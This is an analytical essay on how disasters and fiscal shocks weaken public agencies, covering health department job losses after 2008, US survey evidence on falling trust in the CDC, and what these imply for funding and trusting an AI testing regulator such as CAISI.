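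A regulator's budget can also shrink while total government spending holds steady. *The macro-fiscal aftermath of weather-related disasters*, which covers 19 developing countries in Asia, reports stable budget totals after severe disasters. Its case studies suggest that some governments had little room to spend more and moved money between programmes instead. *Natural Disasters and Fiscal Procyclicality* (2026), a working paper on 148 countries, reports that the most damaging disasters push governments towards spending less when the economy is weak. Countries with fiscal rules (standing limits on deficits or spending) largely avoided this. Neither paper gives figures for regulators, but the budget of an agency with few supporters seems easy to cut.

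### Why local governments lose more

Local governments have fewer ways to absorb a shock. *Local Public Finance Dynamics and Hurricane Shocks* (Jerch, Kahn and Lin, 2020) found that a major hurricane reduced the revenue of towns and counties in US Atlantic and Gulf coast states by 6% to 7%, and that the loss lasted at least ten years. Outside aid softened the loss at first, according to NBER's *Hurricanes’ Long-Term Impact on Municipal Revenue and Services*, but people moved away and property values fell. Six to ten years after a hurricane, local tax revenue was still 7.2% lower than it would have been without one.

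After the 2023 wildfires, Maui County in Hawaii lowered its property tax revenue forecast from $535 million to $515 million. To close the gap, the mayor proposed cuts that included the fire department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Local Fiscal Effects of Disasters*. The department faced these cuts even though its value was obvious after the deadliest American wildfire in a century.

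State governments fare better because they receive federal money. Miao, Hou and Abrigo (2016) found that federal transfers largely financed the extra spending of American states after disasters between 1970 and 2013. The United States and the United Kingdom have no higher level of government to support them, but unlike a county, each can borrow in its own currency. The hurricane results therefore probably overstate what a national agency would lose.

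### American health departments after 2008

The recession that began in the United States in late 2007 is the best-documented case of a financial shock that weakened public agencies before an emergency. Local health departments lost 23,000 jobs in 2008 and 2009, about 15% of their workforce, according to *Local Health Department Job Losses and Program Cuts* (2010), a survey by the National Association of County and City Health Officials. In the second half of 2009 alone, they cut the hours of another 13,000 employees or put them on compulsory unpaid leave.

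In early 2010, 38% of departments had a smaller budget than the year before. The share would have been 53% without one-time federal money for economic stimulus and the H1N1 influenza pandemic.

Local health departments at first protected emergency preparedness. Only 7% cut it in 2009, while a quarter cut programmes to prevent chronic disease. In 2011, when the national economy was growing again, 23% cut preparedness, according to NACCHO's *Local Health Department Job Losses and Program Cuts* (2012). Some of the H1N1 money had probably run out by then, and departments may have had little else left to cut.

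NACCHO later revised its estimate of the total loss to 37,000 jobs, or 20% of the workforce. NACCHO's *Changes in Local Health Department Workforce and Finance Capacity Since 2008* dates the low point to 2016 and shows that departments had regained only 6,000 jobs by 2019. The population had also grown, so just before COVID-19 arrived, departments had 4.1 full-time-equivalent staff per 10,000 people, down from 5.2.

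The Census Bureau's figures show a much smaller decline. In the series that Wei and colleagues used, state and local governments had 633 health employees per million people in 2008, 653 in 2011, 597 in 2014 and 606 in March 2020. The number fell about 4% from 2008 to 2020, whereas NACCHO's figures imply a fall of about 21% from 2008 to 2019. The Census count includes state agencies and many kinds of clinic, and it counts part-time workers the same as full-time ones, so both could be right if the losses were concentrated in local departments. NACCHO also represents those departments, lobbies for their funding, and relied on data they reported. The local workforce had shrunk by the time COVID-19 arrived, but the public health system as a whole had shrunk much less.

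### Whether the cuts weakened the response to COVID-19

Having fewer staff seems likely to make a response worse, and local officials in Minnesota thought they had too few during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Public Health Workforce Gaps, Impacts, and Improvement Strategies from COVID-19* (Kirkland, Oldfield-Tabbert and colleagues, 2022) reports that a third of respondents to a survey in the state in autumn 2020 rated their department's staffing for the pandemic as ineffective. The researchers' own survey, in mid-2022, covered 70 of the state's 72 local health agencies. About three-quarters said that staff shortages since March 2020 had led them to scale back programmes and services.

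After the pandemic began, extra funding alone would not have filled agencies' vacancies, because too few people were applying. Before the pandemic, 48 agencies had worried about getting permission to create new posts, and 53 had worried about a shortage of applicants. The shortage of applicants grew worse after March 2020 according to 54 agencies, while only 24 said the same about getting permission for new posts.

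These answers do not show that the cuts after 2008 made the response worse. The agencies were recalling conditions from more than two years earlier, and the survey did not cover what had happened to them after the recession or measure infections and deaths. A better test would compare departments that had shrunk with similar ones that had not. There were enough of both to try this. NACCHO's *Changes in Size of Local Health Department Workforce* reports that about a third of departments grew by at least 3% between 2008 and 2010. Even in such a comparison, the places that cut most might also have been poorer or less healthy, and local departments did not control national testing policy or the supply of vaccines. The recession reduced local capacity, and much of the loss remained a decade later, when that capacity was needed in an emergency, but how many infections or deaths resulted from the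 cuts is unknown.

### The end of the COVID-19 grants

Congress gave state and local health departments tens of billions of dollars during the pandemic. Much of the money had an end date and was tied to COVID-19, which is one reason the departments added mostly temporary staff.

In June 2023 Congress took back unspent pandemic funds as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit. The deal cut short a five-year programme that paid for disease intervention specialists, who trace the contacts of people with syphilis and other infections. Concern about public debt led quite directly to the loss of trained staff, although the sum made almost no difference to the debt.

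In March 2025 the federal health department cancelled about $11.4 billion in further grants, on the grounds that the pandemic was over. Many were due to expire within a year or two, but departments had planned around the original dates and were using some of the money for other work. Lubbock, Texas, was using part of its grants to respond to a measles outbreak when it received orders to stop. A group of states sued, and a federal judge blocked the cancellation for them, but some health departments had already laid people off.

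The cancellations were a political decision, so they are poor evidence that a catastrophe drains public money. They are better evidence that it is risky to build an agency on emergency funding. A disaster caused by AI might well bring a burst of money for AI testing, and an agency that used it to hire permanent experts would face the same problem when the grants expired.

### Unpaid weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union

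Russia in the 1990s shows what can happen when a state can no longer pay the people who guard something dangerous. The cause was the collapse of the Soviet Union and its economy, not a mass-casualty disaster. Russian output fell by roughly 40% between 1990 and 1998, and staff in the nuclear and biological weapons complexes often went months without pay. In October 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design centres, killed himself after a long struggle to pay his employees.

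Nuclear security also suffered. In 1992 an engineer at a nuclear research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He took it home in small amounts over several months, hoping to sell it because inflation had reduced the value of his salary. The police found it only by chance. Besides low pay, the loss of Soviet controls made such thefts possible, because the Soviet system had relied on closed borders and close surveillance of staff.

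Foreign governments filled part of the gap. In late 1991 the US Congress authorised $400 million to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, through what became the Nunn-Lugar programme. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center. From 1994 it paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Researchers cannot say how many would otherwise have sold their skills abroad, but the money kept many laboratories working until Russia could pay for more of them itself.

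The case suggests that outside help can preserve expertise in AI oversight at low cost. If a disaster ruined one government's finances, its allies could pay its model testers or employ them for a few years. This would only work if the allies had money to spare. In the 1990s the donors were rich and at peace, which they would not be after a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic.

### What AI oversight costs

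The America First Policy Institute reports that CAISI, the US body that tests AI models, has received only $30 million since its founding in 2024. It has 20 to 30 full-time employees and no regular annual appropriation. Committed funding is $39 million for Singapore's institute, $36 million for Canada's and more than $330 million for the UK's. All these figures are totals over different periods, so they do not show what each body spends in a year. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to give CAISI $50–100 million a year.

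Public debt from a catastrophe would not leave a rich country unable to pay for AI oversight, because the sums involved are too small. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so even $100 million would be about one dollar in every 70,000. A government that could not afford this could not afford an army or a pension system either. This rules out the simplest version of the argument that a catastrophe would weaken oversight by straining budgets.

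Governments under pressure to save money sometimes cut small programmes as well as large ones. Federal debt grew sharply after the 2008 crisis, and in 2011 a dispute over it led Congress to legislate automatic cuts. From March 2013 these took about 5% from most domestic programmes that depended on annual funding, whatever their size or purpose. CAISI would be even more exposed to a cut of this kind, because it has no budget line of its own and would have to compete with the rest of its parent agency for the remaining money.

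Limits on public pay could do more harm. The United States froze the basic pay scales of civilian federal employees from 2011 to 2013, and the UK froze most public-sector pay for two years and then limited rises to 1%. Such a freeze would widen the gap between government salaries and those at AI companies, unless the recession also hit the companies. Exempting fifty model testers would cost almost nothing, but a minister freezing nurses' pay might find the exemption hard to defend.

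AI agencies also need expensive computing to test models. The America First Policy Institute notes that CAISI therefore employs fewer people for its budget than most agencies do. After a budget cut, CAISI might keep all its staff and still run fewer tests, a loss that headcount figures would not show.

### Annual budgets, multi-year funds and fees

An agency that depends on annual appropriations has to win its budget again every year, including the years just after a disaster. This gives elected politicians control, as intended, but makes it hard for the agency to offer staff secure jobs. Multi-year funding would sustain an AI agency through a short crisis, but only if the government honoured it, which it did not do for the disease intervention specialists.

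Fees from industry are a common alternative. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and these now cover about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses. Both regulators are larger and steadier than any AI agency, but companies also legally need their approval to sell a drug or operate a reactor. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, so it has much less to charge for. A government could instead impose a levy on every developer above a certain size.

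Fees do not fully protect a regulator from a budget crisis. During the automatic budget cuts of 2013, the FDA could not spend about $85 million of its fees until Congress released the money the following year. Fee income can also collapse during a disaster. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which is funded almost entirely by application fees, lost about half its income in the spring of 2020 and prepared to put more than 13,000 employees, roughly two-thirds of its staff, on unpaid leave. It called off the plan in August after finding savings and recovering some income. A regulator funded by a levy on AI developers would be vulnerable in the same way if a catastrophe bankrupted them, so it would need to build up a reserve in good years.

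Regulators funded by fees also risk becoming dependent on the firms that pay them. The FDA negotiates with the drug industry every five years over the fees and how quickly it will review applications. Reviews have become much faster, but critics argue that the deadlines push reviewers to approve drugs before resolving doubts about safety. The nuclear industry also gained some control over costs. As reactors closed during the 2010s, fewer plants were left to share the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs, and a law that took effect in 2019 capped their annual fees.

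The problem could be worse in AI, because a handful of companies develop the most capable models. If one of them paid a quarter of the regulator's budget, the regulator would find it hard to ignore that company's threat to move abroad or stop cooperating. A levy fixed in law, with no regular negotiation and no link to how many models the regulator approves, would reduce that pressure. Some public funding would still help the regulator pay its testers if a large developer failed or refused to pay.

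## How trust in health agencies and scientists fell after COVID-19

A government can restore an agency's staff and budget, but it cannot order people to trust the agency again. In 2019, 64% of Americans thought the CDC was doing an excellent or good job. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that only 26% did in September 2026, the lowest share since Gallup first asked in 2003.

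The rating fell to 40% between 2019 and 2021, as many Republicans and independents turned against the agency, and stayed there until 2024. It fell again after President Trump returned to office and his administration replaced the agency's leaders, as Democrats turned against it too. The pandemic could have directly caused only the first drop, and probably did not cause all of it. In other countries, some epidemics lowered trust, but others left it unchanged or raised it.

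### What the American surveys asked

Gallup asks people to rate the CDC's work, while other pollsters ask whether people trust it. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, asks whether people trust the CDC's information on vaccines. *One Year In* (2026), a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, measures trust in the CDC's health recommendations. In *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*, Melchinger, Omer and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

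*Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) tracked trust in medical care. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's series on trust in scientists.

| Series | Subject of the question | Answers that count as trust | Sample | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
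| Gallup, from Adkins | How good a job the CDC is doing | Excellent, good | About 600 (Sept 2026) | 64% (2019), 40% (2021), 40% (2024), 31% (2025), 26% (2026) |
| KFF | Trust in the CDC for reliable information, on coronavirus in 2020 and on vaccines later | A great deal, a fair amount | 1,426 (Jan 2026) | 85% (Mar 2020), 57% (Jul 2025), 47% (Jan 2026) |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health | Trust in the CDC's recommendations to improve health | A great deal, somewhat | 2,205 (Mar–Apr 2026) | 74% (Feb 2022), 77% (Jul 2023), 78% (Nov 2023), 77% (Mar 2025), 50% (2026) |
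| Melchinger and colleagues | Confidence in the CDC, from 1 to 5 | 4 or 5 | 828 (Sept 2024) | 82% (Feb 2020), 68% (May 2020), 56% (Jun 2022), 60% (Sept 2024) |
| Perlis and colleagues | Trust in physicians and hospitals to do what is right | A lot | 443,455 people over 24 surveys | 71.5% (Apr 2020), 40.1% (Jan 2024) |
| Pew, from Kennedy and Kikuchi | Confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest | A great deal, a fair amount | 5,111 (Oct 2025) | 86% (Jan 2019), 87% (Apr 2020), 73% (Oct 2023), 77% (Oct 2025) |

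In three of these polls, the share of respondents who approved of the CDC or trusted it ranged from 26% to 50% in 2026. Grabenstein (2026), in *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, mentions a fourth poll, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, in which about 60% found the agency trustworthy. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the answer options. Gallup counts a rating of "only fair" against an agency, whereas KFF counts "a fair amount" of trust in its favour.

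The same thing happens with politically uncontroversial agencies. In August 2025, 69% of Americans had a favourable view of the Postal Service in a Pew survey, according to GovExec (2025). A month later, only 56% rated its work excellent or good in Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025).

Changes within one survey series are more informative than levels of trust, but several series begin when trust was unusually high. People often rally behind the authorities at the start of a crisis. Perlis and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who rated doctors as highly ethical rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020. Their own series begins in April 2020, so part of the fall they measured may be trust returning to its earlier level.

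In Pew's surveys, whether Democrats lost confidence in scientists depends on the starting point. The share with a great deal of confidence was 43% in January 2019, rose to 55% in November 2020 and was 44% in October 2025. That is 11 points below the peak but about the same as before the pandemic. The Republican share fell by either measure, from 27% in 2019 to 13% in 2025.

The estimate of a 31-point fall in trust has other weaknesses. Perlis and colleagues counted only people who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot", so the fall includes anyone who moved from "a lot" to "some". In the spring and summer of 2023, 42% chose "a lot", 47% chose "some", and fewer than 3% had no trust at all. The respondents also came from commercial internet panels, not a random sample of the population.

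The question's wording also changed. Until August 2022, Perlis and colleagues asked whether doctors and hospitals would do the right thing to handle the coronavirus outbreak, and afterwards simply whether they would do what is right. About 4,000 people answered both versions in 2023, and their answers correlated strongly (0.76). People who scored high on one version therefore tended to score high on the other, but the two versions could still produce different percentages, which would distort a trend that spans the change.

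KFF's series has a similar break. *Public trust in CDC wanes in wake of vaccine schedule changes*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes KFF comparing trust in the CDC on the coronavirus in 2020 with trust in it on vaccines now. The change of subject may account for some of the 38-point fall, since someone could have trusted the agency about a new virus while doubting it about vaccines.

Unlike the others, Harvard's series was flat from 2022 to 2025, but it began in February 2022, after most of the early fall had happened. Its sudden drop to 50% may be slightly overstated. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg centre, told Grabenstein that the pollsters had asked about the CDC straight after two openly political questions, which made partisan answers more likely. But Gallup and KFF also found sharp falls among Democrats, so question order cannot explain the whole drop.

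Only Melchinger and colleagues, among the teams in the table, have a reading from early February 2020, just before the virus spread widely in the United States. They also found a partial recovery after 2022. For the CDC it was only four points and not statistically significant, but confidence in local health departments rose 19 points between 2022 and 2024, to above its pre-pandemic level.

### Who lost trust, and when

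Republicans account for much of the early fall in trust. In March 2020, 90% of them trusted the CDC's information, according to KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025). By September 2023 only 40% did, compared with 88% of Democrats. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell much less, from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021, and has changed little since, according to Kennedy and Kikuchi.

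In 2025 and 2026, trust fell most among Democrats rather than Republicans. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) found that Democrats' trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 92% to 34% in a single year, and independents' from 77% to 47%. Republicans' trust rose slightly, from 63% to 67%. In Gallup's 2024 poll, Democrats rated the CDC's work 46 points higher than Republicans did. By September 2026, as Adkins notes, Republicans rated it 12 points higher than Democrats did.

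This second fall was mostly a reaction to who ran the agency. Democrats' confidence in scientists was 90% in October 2025, about the same as before. *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (SSRS, 2026) reports that people were significantly more confident in information from the agencies' career scientists than in information from their leaders. Similarly, *Public Confidence in One’s Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that people still trusted their own doctors but trusted national health institutions less than before Trump's second term.

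Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary since 2025, cut the number of diseases that the government recommends vaccinating all children against. He predicted that the change would rebuild trust. KFF found that among people who had heard about the change, 53% trusted federal health agencies less as a result and 14% trusted them more.

### How much the pandemic caused

Gallup's ratings of other agencies help separate the effect of the pandemic from that of other events between 2019 and 2021, such as the change of president. *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021) covers 13 agencies that Americans rated in both years. The CDC's rating fell 24 points. The ratings of the other 12 agencies, most of which had little to do with the virus, fell by about 9 points on average. If the CDC's rating would otherwise have fallen by that average, about 15 points of its drop were specific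 to the CDC.

The CDC lost a further 14 points after 2024. By this rough estimate, the pandemic and the agency's handling of it explain about 15 of the 38 points the CDC lost between 2019 and 2026. The estimate could be too low, because the pandemic may have reduced trust in the whole government. It could also be too high, because Trump quarrelled publicly with federal health experts in 2020, which gave his supporters a political reason to distrust the CDC in particular.

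Independents are a useful check because they have less reason to change their minds when the presidency changes parties. Their rating of the CDC fell 28 points, compared with an average of about 13 for the other agencies, so the CDC's extra loss was again about 15 points. Among Republicans the extra loss was about 35 points, while Democrats' ratings rose.

Republicans' rating of the CDC stayed low after Trump returned to office. If they had disliked the agency only because a Democrat was president, the rating should have returned to about 70%, but by September 2026 it had reached just 32%. The damage had lasted, though the pandemic need not have been its only cause. In September 2025 Republicans still rated nearly every agency no better than they had in 2019, and Kennedy had spent years attacking the CDC before he took charge of it.

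Such falls don't always last. The CDC's rating dropped from 60% to 50% in 2014, when the United States had a few Ebola cases, but had risen to 66% by 2017. After COVID-19, the rating did not rebound between 2021 and 2024.

The effects of the pandemic itself are harder to separate from those of the government's response. Democrats lived through the same pandemic, and most of them kept trusting the CDC until 2025, so deaths and disruption on this scale do not by themselves destroy trust. Some evidence suggests that mistakes mattered. Melchinger and colleagues found that high confidence in the CDC fell from 82% to 68% between February and May 2020. In those months the agency sent out faulty test kits and reversed its advice on whether healthy people should wear masks. In 2022 Rochelle Walensky, the CDC's director at the time, acknowledged that the agency's response had fallen short.

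People's own explanations also suggest that their trust depended more on how the agencies behaved than on how many people died. In early 2022, SteelFisher and colleagues asked Americans why they trusted or distrusted the agencies (*Trust in US Federal, State, and Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19*, 2023). People with high trust mostly said the agencies had followed the science, and rarely cited control of the virus. Those with low trust complained of political influence and inconsistent advice. These answers may partly be rationalisations, since people can pick up a reason for distrust from a politician they already support.

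Some of the distrust was therefore fair. But Republicans and Democrats lived through the same CDC mistakes, and judging the agency's competence alone would not have lowered trust by 57 points among Republicans while raising it by 11 among Democrats.

The pandemic may also have contributed indirectly to the fall in trust since 2025. Kennedy gained a much larger following by opposing COVID-19 vaccines and restrictions, and he probably would not have become health secretary without the pandemic. If so, it damaged trust first among Republicans and then, through the people it helped bring to power, among Democrats. This is plausible, but surveys cannot test it, and an administration hostile to the CDC could have taken office for other reasons.

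### Whether distrust spread to other bodies

Distrust of the CDC threatens AI oversight mainly if it spreads to other agencies, and the early evidence is mildly reassuring. The Gallup rating of the FDA, which authorised the vaccines, fell only 4 points between 2019 and 2021. Melchinger and colleagues also found little change in confidence in the agency between 2020 and 2024.

The FDA's average combines opposite changes by party. Democrats' rating of the agency rose by 25 points between 2019 and 2021, while Republicans rated all 13 agencies lower. Other measures suggest a broader loss of trust. The Pew Research Center found that between 2020 and 2023 Americans lost confidence in all eight groups it asked about, including scientists, journalists, business leaders and the military. *The surprising truth about trust in science* describes a sharp drop in 2022 in the share of Americans with a great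 deal of confidence in the scientific community, and links it to a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. Distrust of the health agencies may have spread to these other groups and institutions, or something else may have lowered trust in all of them at once.

In 2025 the FDA's rating fell 7 points, and by September 2026 it was 25%, about the same as the CDC's. Kennedy oversees both agencies. If shared leadership was the reason, an AI testing body would be most at risk from distrust of the department it belongs to. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so an unpopular commerce secretary might damage trust in it even if a scandal over health advice did not. Nobody has measured this, and most Americans have probably never heard of CAISI.

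### Epidemics in other countries

Trust in science fell modestly across the world. Gale reports in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* that 77% of people in the countries covered had at least some trust in science in 2018, 80% in 2020 and 72% in 2025. A rally followed by disappointment would produce this pattern, but the survey cannot establish the cause. Strong trust fell most among people struggling financially, by 16 points between 2020 and 2025, compared with 10 points among those living comfortably.

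Switzerland had a similar experience on a smaller scale with the H1N1 influenza of 2009. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) draws on a postal survey about bird flu that was already under way when the new virus appeared. People who replied after the outbreak began were slightly more trusting than those who had replied before. When the researchers questioned the same 602 people a year later, trust had fallen in seven of eight institutions, most of all in the World Health Organization, the drug industry and medical organisations.

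The same people answered both times, so a change in who took part cannot explain the fall. But the survey had no comparison group untouched by the outbreak, so other events that year could have contributed. H1N1 turned out to be much milder than officials had feared. Most Swiss people declined the vaccine, and governments were left with large unused stocks. An agency can apparently lose trust by preparing for a disaster that does not happen, as well as by failing to prevent one.

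Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024), in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, surveyed 5,448 people in Finland in five rounds between April 2020 and March 2022. In contrast to the declines elsewhere, the share who thought the national health institute had handled the crisis well rose over the two years, as did trust in official information about vaccines. Trust in the health ministry, which made the political decisions, fell early in the pandemic and later recovered, while trust in university experts fell somewhat.

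Critics accused the Finnish institute of reacting too slowly in the spring of 2020, and in late 2021 it disagreed openly with the ministry over restrictions. But no major Finnish party opposed vaccination, and at first the opposition held back from criticising the government. Supporters of the right-wing populist Finns Party still trusted the institute less than other voters did. Finland also had far fewer deaths per person than the United States, about one for every 1,100 people by the end of 2022, compared with roughly one for every 300. Finns therefore had less to blame anyone for, so the comparison cannot show that political restraint protected trust.

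Perlis and colleagues mention a large Chinese study in which trust in doctors rose markedly during the country's response to COVID-19. Trust had been low beforehand, and the state presented doctors as leading the fight against the disease. Respondents in an authoritarian state may also hesitate to criticise an official campaign.

None of these surveys ran long enough to show whether an epidemic permanently changes trust. *Revenge of the Experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2021) studies people who lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25, when political attitudes tend to form. It combines records of epidemics since 1970 with a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries. People with greater exposure at that age trusted scientists less many years later and were more doubtful that scientists' work benefited the public, but they thought no worse of science itself.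 The loss of trust was concentrated among people with little scientific education.

In *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (2020), the same economists found that going from no exposure to the highest exposure in early adulthood also lowered the chance that a person had confidence in the national government, by about 5 percentage points. The effect was larger where the government had been weak when the epidemic struck, which suggests that a poor response caused some of the loss of confidence.

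These findings are the best evidence that an epidemic can reduce trust for decades. They come from comparisons between age groups within countries, so they capture only the extra distrust among people who were young at the time and would miss any change that affected everyone equally. The effect, 5 points at the highest exposure, is also small compared with the swings in American opinion of the CDC. Still, people who were 20 in 2020 will vote for another half-century, and some of them will run agencies.

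Evidence from the 1918 influenza pandemic concerns trust in strangers, which is not the same as trust in a regulator. *Epidemics and Trust* (Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, 2021) studied Americans whose ancestors had emigrated from countries that the pandemic hit to differing degrees. For each additional death per thousand people in the ancestral country, descendants were 1.4 percentage points less likely to say that most people can be trusted. Comparing people who all live in the United States reduced the influence of present-day conditions, but countries with high influenza mortality may have differed in other ways that families also passed on, such as poverty.

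In West Africa, Ebola appears to have had the opposite effect. Flückiger, Ludwig and Sina Önder (2019), in *Ebola and State Legitimacy*, compared surveys from before and after the 2014–2016 epidemic in places with many and few cases. Trust in government authorities rose more where the disease had been worse. The effect was stronger where governments had responded relatively strongly, and people in hard-hit areas seem to have valued the control measures more.

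This method measures the difference between heavily and lightly affected areas, so it does not show that trust rose in those countries as a whole. *Public Health and Public Trust* (Blair, Morse and Tsai, 2017) found that during the epidemic, people in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, who had suffered hardship because of Ebola trusted the government less than those who had not. The two findings are compatible if people resented the government while they were suffering and gave it credit once the epidemic was over. Distrustful people may also have been more likely to report hardship.

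Several differences might explain why trust rose in some places and fell in others. People in the worst-hit parts of West Africa could see the danger around them and watch it recede as the authorities acted. The Swiss saw an expensive campaign against a disease that made few of them seriously ill. In the United States the parties took opposite sides on masks, closures and eventually vaccines, while Finland's main parties were far less divided on them. The starting level could matter too, because people had little trust in West African governments to begin with but a great deal in the CDC.

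There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that the size of a disaster is a poor guide to its effect on trust. Ebola was far deadlier than H1N1 to those who caught it, yet H1N1 left people more distrustful. A disaster caused by AI might therefore raise trust in an AI agency that visibly brought it under control. It would be more likely to lower trust if the agency had tested the system beforehand and given no warning.

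### Whether openness protects trust

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested whether officials should be frank about bad news. More than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a vaccine. Some read vague reassurance, while others read clear information that was either favourable or unfavourable.

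Clear information, even when it was unfavourable, left people more trusting of health authorities than vague reassurance did. Unfavourable information also made people less willing to take the vaccine. Vagueness did not make them more willing, and it made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The drawback of honesty was immediate, while its benefit would come in a later emergency, when the agency might have a different director and face a different problem.

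Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than admitting a defect. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. When a news item gave a range around a figure such as the unemployment rate, readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. Vague verbal warnings that the number might be wrong reduced trust more than a numerical range did.

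Claiming too much certainty can reduce trust later. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science*, showed Americans different accounts of projected COVID-19 deaths. Playing down the uncertainty increased support for using the projections at first, but news that scientists had revised them could cancel the gain or reduce trust in science. The CDC's reversal on masks was a real example. The agency might have lost less trust if officials had said in February 2020 how little they knew.

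All these experiments measured reactions soon after people had read a short text, so they cannot show whether the trust gained lasts for months or survives a campaign by politicians who say the agency is lying. Openness also does little to address doubts about who controls an agency. In July 2025, 63% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, told KFF that they had little or no confidence in health agencies to act without outside interference. The experiments support having an AI agency publish its bad test results promptly, but the agency would still have to persuade people that neither ministers nor developers had decided which results to publish.

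## Whether an AI regulator needs public trust

An AI regulator could do most of its routine work without much public trust, because it would supervise a few companies that the law can compel to cooperate. It would need trust more in an emergency, when it might have to warn the public or shut down a service that millions of people use. Distrust can help a regulator get its powers. In American polls from late 2026, most people want more regulation of AI, although few have confidence in the politicians who would have to provide it.

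### Trust and infection rates in the pandemic

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It used modelled estimates of infections because official counts missed many cases. It adjusted these estimates for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as climate, altitude, population density and national income, and then compared the adjusted rates with 28 possible explanations, one at a time.

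Countries had fewer infections where people had more trust in the government, and also where they had more trust in one another. The researchers estimate that, if both links were causal, about 13% of the world's infections (range 6% to 18%) would have been prevented if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40% (24% to 51%) if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people. Trust in science had no significant link with infections.

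The standard indices of pandemic preparedness and ratings of government effectiveness didn't either. This is some evidence against the idea that losing state capacity leaves a country worse off in the next emergency. The United States scored highest on one of these indices in 2019. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that the indices overlook poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. Like other national measures, the indices could also miss the condition of a particular agency.

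The comparison cannot show that trust prevented infections. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to be unequal and corrupt, and inequality and corruption could have led to more infections. Some of the trust surveys took place during the pandemic, so a good response may have raised trust. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids this timing problem by using surveys from 2002 to 2018. It reports lower COVID-19 mortality where Americans had trusted one another more, though income inequality may explain part of the difference.

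The larger estimate is for trust in other people, which a regulator can do little to change. People may accept a restriction more readily if they expect their neighbours to accept it too. A regulator can gain or lose the public's trust in it, but the closest measure of that trust, trust in government, had the smaller estimate.

### Trust and vaccination

Perlis and colleagues found that in 2023, 86% of Americans who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" had received a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 68% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and similar differences, the odds of vaccination were 4.9 times as high among people with a lot of trust as among people with none. Political affiliation did not explain the link. When the researchers also accounted for trust in scientists and in people generally, the ratio fell to 1.9. Much of the link therefore reflected a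 broader tendency to trust.

Perlis and colleagues also followed unvaccinated people from one survey to the next. Those who reported high trust in the first survey were more likely to have had the vaccine by the second. Because they reported their trust before being vaccinated, they are less likely to have been justifying a choice they had already made.

*Outsciencing the scientists* (Heyerdahl, Borzykh and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 7,000 adults in seven European countries, conducted in December 2020, just before vaccination began. People who trusted scientists had 3.7 times the odds of intending to accept a vaccine, but they were not significantly more willing to take paracetamol, a familiar painkiller. Trust may matter most when a product is new and people cannot judge it from experience, which would often be true of the systems an AI regulator had to warn about.

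The evidence on other precautions is more mixed. Gill, Thorpe and colleagues (2026), in *Association between trusted sources of information and COVID-19 protective behaviors*, studied about 600 residents of public housing in New York in 2022 and 2023. Older people who trusted the federal government for information were 34% more likely to wear a mask in restaurants, but younger adults showed no such link. Trust in doctors was not linked to any precaution in either group, but about 95% of participants trusted doctors, which left very few others to compare them with. Trust in a faith leader had the strongest links with masks and home testing.

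### Why AI regulation may be different

A serious objection to applying any of this to AI is that an AI regulator would mainly supervise the few companies that develop the most capable models. During a pandemic, by contrast, a health agency needs millions of people to change how they live, and it cannot check on most of them. With the right legal powers, an AI regulator could demand documents, send inspectors, impose fines and ask a court to stop a release, and the companies would have to comply whether or not the public trusted it. Financial regulators already work this way, even though many people could not name the body that supervises their bank.

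Tax collection shows how much legal compulsion can achieve without trust. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport only about 1% of their wages, which employers report to the agency and withhold tax from, but about 55% of the kinds of income that nobody else reports. Trust cannot explain that gap, because the same agency collects the tax on both. If AI oversight is similar, the public's loss of trust after COVID-19 matters much less than a loss of inspectors or legal powers would.

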